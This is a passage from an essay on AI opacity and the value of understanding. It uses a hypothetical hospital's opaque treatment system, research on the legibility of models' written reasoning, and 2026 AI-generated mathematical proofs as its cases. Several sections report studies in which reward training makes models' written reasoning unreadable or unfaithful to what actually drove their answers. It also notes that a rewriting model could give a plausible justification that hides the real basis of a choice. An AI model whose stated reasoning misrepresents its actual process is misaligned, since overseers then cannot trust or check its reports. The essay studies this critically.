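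His main example is nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. Journalists found that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the prediction. A Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for such care more than doubled after the tool was introduced. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed. The nine-in-ten figure isn't the tool's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Still, the company could have published both figures without revealing any code, and regulators would then have had good reason to investigate.

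Companies usually defend secrecy by citing trade secrets or the risk that people will game a published system. Cofone replies that people can game a system only if they can easily change how they score on its criteria without really improving their position. Someone who pays bills on time for years to raise a credit score, for example, has become a better borrower. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* proposes that courts presume in favour of further disclosure when a system's errors fall mostly on one side or on one group, unless the decision-maker can justify them.

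The gaming defence is sometimes sound, and where it is, seeking a good score can produce secrecy as well as complexity. People can aim at a metric only if they know what it is, so its owner has an honest reason to hide it. Someone who benefits from opacity did not necessarily choose it for that reason. A's maker would profit from it, but two more patients in every hundred would also survive. The charge of self-interest is strongest when a readable alternative exists or the owner withholds simple figures about results. Self-interest explains little about the opacity of large language models, since no company is withholding a readable version.

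### Training for correct answers alone

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so people might be able to follow an otherwise opaque system by reading what it writes. But developers often train these models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earned a reward, and the reward may depend only on the final answer. The written steps can then change in any way that doesn't lower the score.

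Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested whether people could still check a model's steps when it was rewarded only for correct answers. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics, then gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right. The contractors judged solutions from before the training reliably, but were slower and less accurate with those produced as training went on. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The model had begun to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible even when the answer was correct. The contractors' accuracy fell most on problems that the model could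 not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

The researchers then added a much smaller model as a checker. In one role, the large model earned rewards for correct solutions that the checker rated as correct. In another, it earned them for wrong solutions that the checker rated as correct, and the checker trained on these before the next round. By the end, people could check the solutions from the first role as well as they could before any of this training. But accuracy rose by only about half as much as under training for correctness alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

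Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to each rate one type of reasoning on a five-point scale. Reasoning from DeepSeek R1, a model known for reasoning at length, scored 3.46 for how easy it was to follow step by step, while correct reasoning generated by a simple algorithm scored 4.84. Yet when the researchers trained four smaller models on each type, R1's reasoning produced the highest accuracy in three of them. The study measured readers' impressions of the text, not whether they could find mistakes in it, and R1's wordiness may account for some of the difference.

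Later experiments have mostly used other models as readers. This is weaker evidence about people, although Kirchner and colleagues found that solutions small models could check were also easier for their contractors to check. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained three small models on school mathematics, either by having them imitate written solutions or rewarding correct answers. Other models then saw part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer it was leading to. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to use after training by reward, but there was almost no difference for Qwen.

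Before training, Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop writing once it had answered. Sullivan and Koller infer that reasoning drifts away from ordinary language when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems. If so, the hardest and most valuable tasks would produce the least readable reasoning. But one exception among three small models is weak evidence. They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach. This does not show that accurate models have to produce less readable reasoning, because their definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. A model can count as drifting if it becomes surer of the right answer than people are, even if its reasoning reads the same as before.

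In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model for correct answers on 40 tasks and found mixed effects on its reasoning. They tested whether a second model reached the same answer from the reasoning alone as it did when it also saw the question. After training, this happened less often on 17 tasks. On 19 tasks, the trained model's answer came to depend less on its own reasoning, so cutting the reasoning short changed the answer less than before. When the researchers also rewarded the second model's agreement and the answer's dependence on the reasoning, both improved and accuracy did not suffer, so the declines were avoidable, at least on these tasks.

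A comparison of finished models also suggests that accuracy and readability can go together. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models. They gave weaker models successively longer portions of each piece and recorded how often they solved the problem. More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, but the correlation was weak, at −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh for usefulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking came first and was among the four most accurate. The models differ in many ways besides their training rewards, so we can't tell from the correlation what caused this pattern.

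*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids the tax by leaving the problem-solving model unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions. The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems and the rewritten solutions on 56.9%, while a single model trained in roughly the older way was right on 22.3%. The paper did not test the rewritten solutions on people, and even if people find them easy to check, they may not show how the solver reached its answers. A similar rewriting model could give the hospital's doctors a sound medical case for one of A's choices when A had relied on something else.

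### Recovering the reasons afterwards

Interpretability research tries to find out what a system relied on. One common approach is to build a simpler model that imitates the opaque one and read that instead. Rudin objects that an imitation which agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about it 10% of the time, and that even one whose outputs match perfectly may rely on different facts. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a model that included race to COMPAS's scores and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so COMPAS could have produced much the same scores without using race.

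*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a system's written reasoning is often an unfaithful record of its internal process. It cites 2023 work by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, and justified their choices with reasons that did not mention the pattern.

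Other researchers look inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One group of internal components estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. The researchers tested their accounts of the model by suppressing or altering components and checking whether its output changed as they expected. They said the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

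This work weakens claim 2 because a system that is opaque when it is chosen may be understood later. People have already learned from Go and chess programs whose calculations they could not follow. If researchers could reliably recover a system's reasons, the hospital could choose A for its score and study it afterwards. If they succeeded one time in four, the hospital would still be treating most patients for reasons that nobody had recovered.

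## Understanding and why it might matter when the answers are right

Suppose researchers never find out why System A chooses the drugs it does, but its choices are right anyway. Patients get better, and nobody can say why one patient needed a different drug from another. According to claim 3, something worth having is still missing. The hospital already has many true beliefs about which drug suits which patient, so whether claim 3 is right depends on what understanding is.

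### What a true answer can leave out

Grimm (2011), in *The Value of Understanding*, takes an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. A man comes home to find that his house has burned down. After a careful investigation, the fire chief tells him that faulty wiring caused the fire. The man now knows the cause, because his belief is true and comes from a reliable source. But if he can't see how faulty wiring could start a fire, he doesn't understand why his house burned down.

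Philosophers disagree about what the man lacks, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reviews their answers. For Jonathan Kvanvig, it is a grasp of how separate pieces of information fit together. Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt emphasise what a person can do. For example, a mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and predict what will happen if she changes a part. Alison Hills calls this sort of ability "cognitive control". Someone may believe, because another person told her, that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how the two ideas are connected. She has cognitive control once she can use the connection to work out other cases, such as whether she owes the same help to a rich friend who has lost his wallet.

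Other philosophers deny that these abilities set understanding apart. Kareem Khalifa thinks scientists already exercise them whenever they test an explanation, and *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (Grimm, 2006) argues that understanding is a kind of knowledge. If Grimm is right, the fire chief simply knows more than the homeowner about how the facts are connected. Claim 3 makes sense on either view, because the homeowner has the right answer and still lacks something the chief has.

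Accurate prediction isn't enough for understanding either. In *The Theory of Everything*, the opening chapter of one of his books, the physicist David Deutsch imagines memorising a formula that gives the position of any planet at any time. The formula covers infinitely more cases than an archive of past observations, but he thinks it expresses no more understanding of why planets move as they do. General relativity does express that understanding, because it explains gravity by the curvature of space and time. Someone with only the formula could predict where the planets will be on new dates, but might not know how they would move if the Sun were half as heavy.

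People also can't rely on feeling that they understand. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they know how a helicopter stays up, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly wrong. De Regt argues that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Grimm uses "subjective understanding" to mean grasping a model that makes sense to the person, and someone who explains her week by the zodiac may have it. Objective understanding also requires the model to be accurate. A doctor who reads a fluent account of one of A's choices may therefore feel that she understands the choice when she doesn't.

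The account a doctor reads might also be right by luck. Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to turn every falsehood in a bad history book into a truth. He thinks this reader could come to understand the history if what she grasps is accurate and fits the evidence she has. Pritchard objects that understanding has to come from a reliable source. If a second program wrote a medical argument for A's choice of drug that was sound only by chance, the doctor could still learn from it why the drug works on Kvanvig's view, but not on Pritchard's.

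### Whether telling someone is enough

Understanding seems harder to pass on than knowledge. A stranger can let you know when the next train leaves just by telling you, but a teacher can explain type 2 diabetes well to a class that still doesn't understand it. Hills's explanation is that understanding is an ability, and people rarely acquire abilities just by being told things. Linda Zagzebski argues that each person has to grasp things first-hand.

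Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, calls philosophers who hold such views pessimists and their opponents optimists. Optimists reply that believing is first-hand too, since nobody can believe something for you, yet people pass on knowledge all the time. *Testifying Understanding* (2015) argues that telling someone something can pass on understanding when the matter is simple, or when it is complex but the listener is expert enough to find it easy. In its example, a newcomer to baseball can't see why a pitcher has deliberately let the batter walk to first base. A friend explains that this batter is dangerous and the next one is poor, and the newcomer understands.

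The two sides may have different listeners in mind. How much an explanation tells a listener depends on what that listener already understands. "We avoided that drug because her kidneys are failing" may be enough for a nurse who knows how the body clears drugs, while the patient's husband learns only that the doctors had a reason. Only System B can supply such a sentence, so System A leaves even the best-prepared listener without an explanation.

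### Learning from a model nobody can read

People may still be able to learn something from A. Understanding a model is different from understanding what it models. An engineer might trace every step of A's calculations and know nothing about the illness. Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that people can also understand a phenomenon through a model without knowing every detail of its calculations. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) summarises her as arguing that people still need to know what the model's results mean and to have evidence that those results describe the phenomenon.

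That evidence can be hard to get. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti describes a network that sorts medical images into cancer and non-cancer by using non-medical information accidentally left in the image. Its results reflect how people prepared the images and provide very little information about cancer. Ratti says such shortcuts are hard to anticipate because the features a network relies on often don't match any meaningful human concept. Testing the network on images from another hospital might expose this shortcut, so scientists can sometimes get the evidence without examining how the network works. But even excellent evidence that a pattern in a scan is associated with cancer doesn't explain why it is. Zhu and colleagues therefore distinguish whether the evidence supports an explanation from whether anyone understands that explanation.

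For claim 3, ignorance of the illness matters most, and A's opacity matters mainly when it hides something about the illness, as it probably does. A saves two more patients per hundred than a system whose reasons clinicians can check, so it may well be using some fact about the illness that they don't know.

### The oracle

Deutsch imagines that an extraterrestrial scientist gives humanity an oracle that predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing. Engineers could describe a spaceship to it and learn that the ship would explode on take-off. They would still have to design the ship, and to prevent the explosion they would have to understand how it was supposed to work. Deutsch concludes that the oracle would replace experiments, but people would need theories as much as ever.

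His argument depends on the oracle only predicting. Heidari and Mohseni's oracle answers any question correctly, so it could presumably supply the design of a ship that doesn't explode. In their examples, it provides a vaccine against a new virus and the structure of a protein that no one has imaged. It doesn't reveal why its answers are correct, and people may be unable to work that out. Heidari and Mohseni think most of us would use the answers, and that we should. Users would still have to decide what to ask and what the answers meant for them, but they couldn't explain why the vaccine works or carry on without the oracle.

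How much they would miss these things depends on what happens to the oracle. If someone takes it away, they can go on making the vaccine from the answers they have written down, but they can't develop a new one when the virus changes. If it stays but begins to fail in new conditions, relying on it may lead them to make mistakes that someone who understood the subject could have predicted. Deutsch gives an everyday example of how knowing the reasons behind an imperfect prediction helps. Given a forecast of wind for tomorrow, he would take more precautions if the forecasters expected it because of a distant hurricane than because of a nearby area of high pressure.

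These cases support one of Heidari and Mohseni's three grounds for valuing understanding, that it lets a community notice, diagnose and correct failures. The hospital could roughly estimate how much this is worth. Suppose its doctors could stay in practice by treating one patient in ten by B's methods. That is 500 of its 5,000 patients a year, and two more in every hundred of them would die than under A, or ten more deaths a year. Suppose also that if the hospital lost both systems for a year, eight in every hundred patients would die if the doctors were in practice, the same rate as under B, and 20 if they were not. The difference is 600 deaths. Staying in practice then saves lives on average if the yearly chance of such a loss is above 10/600, or about 1.7%. If the chance is one in a thousand, staying in practice causes about 17 times as many deaths as it prevents.

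On this ground, understanding matters as insurance against failure, so it matters less as failure becomes less likely. Even when failure is possible, the ground is weaker than it looks, because people can often notice a failure without understanding the system. Ortmann (2025), in *Of opaque oracles*, argues that scientists may rely on an opaque system once trustworthy researchers have established by tests that it is reliable in the relevant context. His example is AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the structures of proteins. The hospital could likewise learn from its death figures that A had begun to fail, but it would need people who understood the illness to work out why and what to do instead.

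Heidari and Mohseni reply that nobody can confirm that a system will stay accurate in new areas, or that it pursues people's goals, without a check that is at least partly independent of the system. They accept that this reason for valuing understanding would be weaker if people could verify both. If the oracle were permanently reliable and everybody knew it, understanding would have no value as insurance.

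### Whether understanding adds anything to a right answer

The limiting case raises an old problem. In Plato's *Meno*, a traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa gets there just as surely as one who knows the way, so it is unclear why knowledge should be worth more. *The Value of Knowledge*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Plato's answer that knowledge is tied down, so the traveller who knows is less likely to lose confidence if the road seems at first to lead the wrong way. This is also a form of insurance, and a traveller who would never have doubted the route gains nothing from it.

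Understanding faces the same difficulty. If it is valuable only because it produces right answers, then people who already have those answers gain nothing from it. Kvanvig and Pritchard think that knowledge is worth no more than its parts, such as truth and justification, but that understanding has a value of its own. To show that understanding would still matter to people with a perfect oracle, they need to identify a value in it other than producing more right answers.

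Grimm tries to find the value of understanding in the way a mind that understands reflects the world. He uses Lewis Carroll's story of Achilles and the Tortoise, in which the Tortoise accepts that a conclusion follows from its premises but never sees that it does. Achilles writes down each truth the Tortoise accepts, but adding more truths to the notebook doesn't help the Tortoise see the connection. The oracle's users could likewise collect many truths without seeing how they connect. In Grimm's view, someone who sees how a change in one thing leads to a change in another reflects reality more deeply than someone who has only accepted that it does.

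This describes well what the users would be missing, but it may not persuade a sceptic that they should mind. Grimm himself is less sure that people value understanding for this purely intellectual reason than that they value it for its practical use.

### Understanding as an achievement

Heidari and Mohseni's second reason for valuing understanding is that it is an achievement worth having for its own sake. Pritchard has done the most to develop this idea. A visitor to Chicago who asks the way to the Sears Tower gets a true belief, but most of the credit belongs to the local who gave the directions. Pritchard thinks understanding is different because it always requires overcoming an obstacle or using a significant ability.

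Understanding why something is so doesn't always involve a strong achievement. A man may understand why his tumble-dryer isn't working as soon as he sees that it is unplugged. Grimm also points out that a homeowner who sees how wiring can start a fire may owe his understanding mostly to the fire chief. If the chief had wrongly blamed a cigarette, the homeowner would have accepted that just as readily. And some plain knowledge is an achievement, as when a detective discovers who committed a murder after months of inquiry. Carter and Gordon, in *On Pritchard, Objectual Understanding and the Value Problem*, criticise the claim that understanding why always involves a strong achievement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they hold that the distinctive value belongs to understanding a wide subject with many connected parts. This version is more plausible, and it fits medicine better than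 it fits simple cases like the tumble-dryer.

This version of the argument still holds if we have a perfect oracle, because working out how an illness behaves is no less of an achievement when a machine already has the answer. The oracle would remove a practical reason for seeking understanding, but it would also make understanding easier to get. Someone with a theory of why the vaccine works could ask whether the theory was true, and try again if it wasn't.

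A more serious objection is that an achievement may be worth a great deal to the person who has it and still give nobody else a reason to make sacrifices for it. Climbing a mountain is still an achievement after someone builds a cable car, but nobody would keep an injured walker off the cable car to protect the climb. Heidari and Mohseni consider an objection of this kind, that the value of understanding may justify individuals in doing science but doesn't justify funders in paying for slower science. The answer to it has to rest mostly on their two other grounds. On its own, the achievement gives the hospital a reason to let doctors study A's choices in their spare time, but it doesn't give a patient any reason to accept a higher risk of death so that her doctor can understand the treatment.

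### Understanding and self-government

The remaining reason to value understanding is collective self-determination. Heidari and Mohseni argue that a society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and that they can't contest or correct what they don't understand. They think this reason, like achievement, would matter just as much however reliable AI became.

That seems too generous. Imagine a town that must either build a flood wall or move the houses nearest the river. With the oracle, it could find out exactly what each plan would cost, how many homes would flood and which families would lose most. The townspeople would have better information than any real town has, without needing to know any hydraulics. Because the oracle is perfect, they would have no errors in its predictions to contest. Self-government doesn't seem to require that they understand why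 the predictions are true.

They do need to understand the choice itself. Someone has to see what the old riverside streets mean to the people who live there, and why the families further up the hill object to paying. Zhu and colleagues similarly say that a materials scientist and a community representative can each understand a new technology well enough for their own responsibilities without having the same knowledge.

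A harder version of the objection supposes that the oracle also knows what the town would choose after a full debate. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to predicting an election with certainty. They say the prediction would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. The comparison shows that people have to take part, but not that they have to understand, since people who understood nothing could still vote.

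Work on moral testimony helps fill the gap. Many people find it odd to settle a moral question, such as whether eating meat is wrong, just by taking an expert's word. Some philosophers, including Hills, explain this by saying that we want to understand moral questions, and that understanding is hard to get from testimony. This explanation is disputed, but it fits the town. A voter who backed the wall only because the oracle recommended it would have no reason of her own to give a neighbour whose garden the wall would destroy.

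So if the answers are always right, this argument for understanding holds only partly. It supports understanding aims, the trade-offs between them and other people's reasons, but gives much less support to understanding mechanisms. The hospital's patients and board need to see what is at stake in choosing a treatment that keeps more people alive but leaves some of them bedridden. They don't need to know why A's drugs work to see that.

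### Anaesthesia and lithium

Heidari and Mohseni still have to account for the lives that would be lost if doctors had to understand treatments before using them. Medicine hasn't generally required this. According to Heidari and Mohseni, doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without completely understanding how it worked, and the same is true of lithium, which is still in use. They don't regard either practice as a mistake, since they would let doctors use a treatment while research into it continues.

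This answer largely works for a treatment that already exists, because people can study it while using it. It works less well when people can keep their understanding only by not using the better method. Heidari and Mohseni recommend that early-career researchers do the skill-building parts of research without AI until they are competent. A scientist who follows this advice loses time. If the hospital adopted the same rule for treating patients, some of them would die, as in the calculation that estimated ten deaths a year.

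They accept that in some emergencies research itself should skip understanding. The stakes must be exceptional, those affected or their representatives must decide democratically, the researchers must disclose what they have done, and later research must prioritise studying the results. These conditions suit a new epidemic better than an ordinary illness that kills a few people in every hundred, year after year. It isn't obvious why a hundred deaths in one month should justify setting understanding aside when the same number spread over a year should not.

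Heidari and Mohseni also reply that deploying something nobody understands has a drawback of its own, because people give up the ability to anticipate, contest and correct the consequences. Anaesthesia is an awkward case for this argument. Doctors can learn from experience how much of an anaesthetic a patient needs, which patients are at risk and when to stop, without knowing how the drug acts on the brain, so they can anticipate and correct many of the consequences. Elgin judges understanding by what a person can do, and by that standard the doctors have some understanding of the drug, though not of its mechanism.

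That also limits how far the example supports the sceptic. It shows that doctors can work safely without one layer of explanation when they have others to fall back on. Someone who gives whatever A selects, with no idea what would call for a different choice, has much less of this support. Practising all of medicine this way would be a much bigger step than using a few unexplained drugs while partly understanding the rest.

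### Depending on experts

Scientists have always relied on colleagues whose work they couldn't check, so dependence on AI might be nothing new. *AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) argues that people's relation to some opaque AI may resemble a layperson's relation to an expert, in ways that could guide its ethical use. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) argues that, on the usual view, depending on colleagues in this way requires trust, which is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do. If a network is opaque in an essential way, scientists who depend on it may have nobody to trust.

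Ortmann, replying partly to Koskinen, says that scientists need reliability from the network and need trust only in the people who tested it. *Living with Uncertainty*, another reply to her, adds that some uncertainty about conclusions is inevitable even when humans do all the work. These replies make a convincing case that scientists may believe what an opaque system predicts. Heidari and Mohseni can accept this, since they allow that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but they answer that understanding is an aim of science in its own right. That is close to claim 3 itself, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts the claim.

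Heidari and Mohseni have a better argument, which is that an expert can explain herself when questioned. If the homeowner asks how wiring could start a fire, the chief can tell him, and he may notice if her explanation is inconsistent. She can also teach an apprentice. The oracle can do neither, because it is described as never saying why its answers are correct. This is a real difference, but it applies to systems that give no reasons, and it would shrink if an AI system could answer such questions well. Heidari and Mohseni would still want people to have the understanding, because in their view an AI that understood the world while no human did would leave society with control but without understanding.

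### Understanding that people have already lost

People also lose understanding in ways that don't involve AI. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments depend on, and few researchers work out by hand what their statistical software computes. If science has coped with these losses, perhaps it can also cope with any that AI causes.

Heidari and Mohseni see two differences between AI and past changes in research. The first is that AI can take over a task and leave nobody who understands it. When most researchers stopped doing a task in the past, specialists, toolmakers or teachers usually still understood it, and others could question them. The second is that earlier tools automated single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can perform the whole research cycle, including the checks that people would otherwise use to catch its mistakes.

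As a general forecast, this claim goes beyond what philosophy alone can show, but it is still a guide to what to look for. The understanding that Heidari and Mohseni want to preserve belongs to a community, whose members divide it among themselves and pass it on to newcomers. A hospital's doctors can therefore forget how to treat an illness without the community losing that understanding, provided enough people elsewhere still know.

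How many people need to understand A's choices depends on why understanding matters. If it matters because it helps people correct failures, a small institute that studies those choices and trains its own successors might be enough for a whole country. But the doctors who used to work out treatments themselves would still have lost an achievement, because nobody at the institute can have it for them. And a public that has to decide what its hospitals should aim for has to understand that choice for itself, however well the institute's staff understand the drugs.

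## Mathematics as a test case

In mathematics, software can certify that a proof is correct even when nobody can say why the theorem holds. Mathematicians who object to such a proof must be worried about more than a wrong answer, so their objections are a good test of claim 3. They have argued about these proofs for fifty years, and in 2026 AI systems began to produce them for some of the subject's most famous problems.

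### The four-colour theorem

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions sharing a border have different colours. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour, and showed that the smallest such map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, a computer confirmed that a map containing it could be four-coloured if some smaller map could. Every map smaller than the smallest one needing five colours can be four-coloured, so that one could be too, which contradicts the supposition.

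Many people can follow that strategy, but nobody could work through all the cases by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof, in the traditional sense, is something mathematicians can survey from beginning to end. He thought Appel and Haken had filled a gap in their proof with the result of a computer experiment. He imagined Martians who trust a brilliant mathematician called Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof, and he asked how relying on a computer was different.

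Heidari and Mohseni argue that mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had devised its strategy and could understand both the strategy and the program that checked the cases, whereas the Martians can't look inside Simon. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof checker could verify from start to finish. That left very little room for doubt about the result, but the cases were no easier to take in.

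In a 1994 essay, the mathematician William Thurston attributed the controversy more to people's wish to understand the proof, as well as to know that the theorem was true, than to doubt about it. In a line quoted in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he said that what mathematicians do "is finding ways for people to understand and think about mathematics." Early in his career, Thurston quickly proved a string of striking theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, but he explained his ideas much less well. Other mathematicians left the area and it died out. He concluded that they had wanted to understand the subject for themselves as well as to have answers. This is one man's account of one small field, but in this case correct proofs, all by a human, seem to have left fewer people working to understand a subject.

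### What a proof checker establishes

Many of the 2026 proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that software can check. The author writes the theorem as a formal statement and the proof as a series of steps. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps. An AI may have produced thousands of faulty arguments first, but that doesn't matter if the final one passes.

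If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, provided that Lean works correctly. But the formal statement may not be the one people care about. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone carelessly defined a prime as any odd number, Lean would accept a very short proof, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Anyone who read the definition would see the mistake. Lean also can't check whether a paper in English makes the same argument as the code. And it doesn't explain why the theorem is true beyond listing the proof's steps, which may number in the millions.

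### From June to October 2026

On 2 June a working group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. The group wrote that proofs give mathematicians both certainty and an understanding of why their conclusions are true, and warned that automation could permanently destroy some of the broader understanding of the field. It suggested that professional bodies might require a human description of the central arguments in machine-made proofs. It also explained that mathematics attracts AI developers because software can check formal proofs without human help, which lets developers generate and check vast numbers of problems and train their models on the results. Few metrics are as easy to compute or as hard to game as whether a formal proof passes this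 check.

In July the mathematician Terence Tao spoke at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports that he divided problem solving into stages: someone finds a proof and verifies it, people explain it, the community accepts it, and eventually it reaches the textbooks. AI is good at the early stages. Tao said mathematicians used to let outcomes speak for themselves, which worked "until we figured out a way to automate outcomes without process." He thought they were very close to having a major result that people had proved and verified but that no human could explain.

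On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an unreleased system had solved one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's answer is that a fluid that starts at rest can develop a singularity in finite time if a suitable smooth force drives it. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for about 88 hours, and verifying it in Lean took another 17 hours.

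Three days later 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which he posted on his blog. More than 8,000 people signed it within a month.

OpenAI then released 722 manuscripts on 6 October, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more.

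### What people have checked since

The September proof is probably right, but its paper and its code don't match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study in which Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team compared the two. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two distinct proofs. NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours* explains that the Clay Institute requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute therefore can't recognise any solution from September before autumn 2028.

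Checking of the October manuscripts has hardly begun. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, and some to contain errors that may be serious. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own area and found seven of them relevant, but only one had been formally verified.

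On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had solved half of another Clay problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists convened by OpenAI checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem, and they accepted the result on 10 November. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them as saying "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, which was 1,147 pages long and still unpublished.

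On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 590 days to read at a line per second, eight hours a day. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that by the next day independent mathematicians had run several proof checkers on it, and every step passed. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* adds that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the formal statement matches the real hypothesis. That should be a much smaller job than reading the proof, since the hypothesis takes only a sentence to state. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet fully understand the proof,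 and wrote that his own summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

If the formal statement is right, Tao's scenario came about in four months. But certifying the proof still required people to understand the problem, though not the proof itself. The physicists had to know exactly what the Yang–Mills problem requires before they could tell that a million lines of code solved it.

### Solving problems as a proxy

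The medallists' main argument is that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to require new ideas, because the problem marked a gap in what people understood. Other mathematicians then studied those ideas, gave talks about them and simplified them for textbooks. A solution was therefore good evidence of new understanding and helped to spread it. AI can now supply the solution without the understanding, which Tao described to a reporter as having "gotten too good at optimising."

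This is Goodhart's law applied to theorems. Solved problems were a measure of understanding because humans had to do the solving, and they become a weaker measure when AI solves them. AI companies also solve famous problems to show how capable their models are, and an incomprehensible proof serves that purpose as well as a clear one.

So far the argument shows only that a solution is weaker evidence of understanding than it used to be. The medallists also fear that mass-produced solutions "could destroy fertile ground". Supervisors give students problems to develop their skills, and somebody has to do the slow work of connecting each new idea to older ones. The evidence for this prediction is thin: one precedent, Thurston's foliations, and a few anecdotes from readers of the October manuscripts. Melissa Lee of Monash University reports that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one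 of his favourite problems, but Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other authors better.

### Mathematicians who disagree

In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), the Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers describes a spectrum of mathematicians. At one end are people who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, and at the other are people who mainly want to understand and value problems as the means. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he doesn't want to tell a large share of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament is wrong. If he is right, problem solving is a proxy for some mathematicians and a goal for others. But the problem-solvers he describes wanted to solve problems themselves, and an AI that solves them first doesn't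 obviously give them what they wanted.

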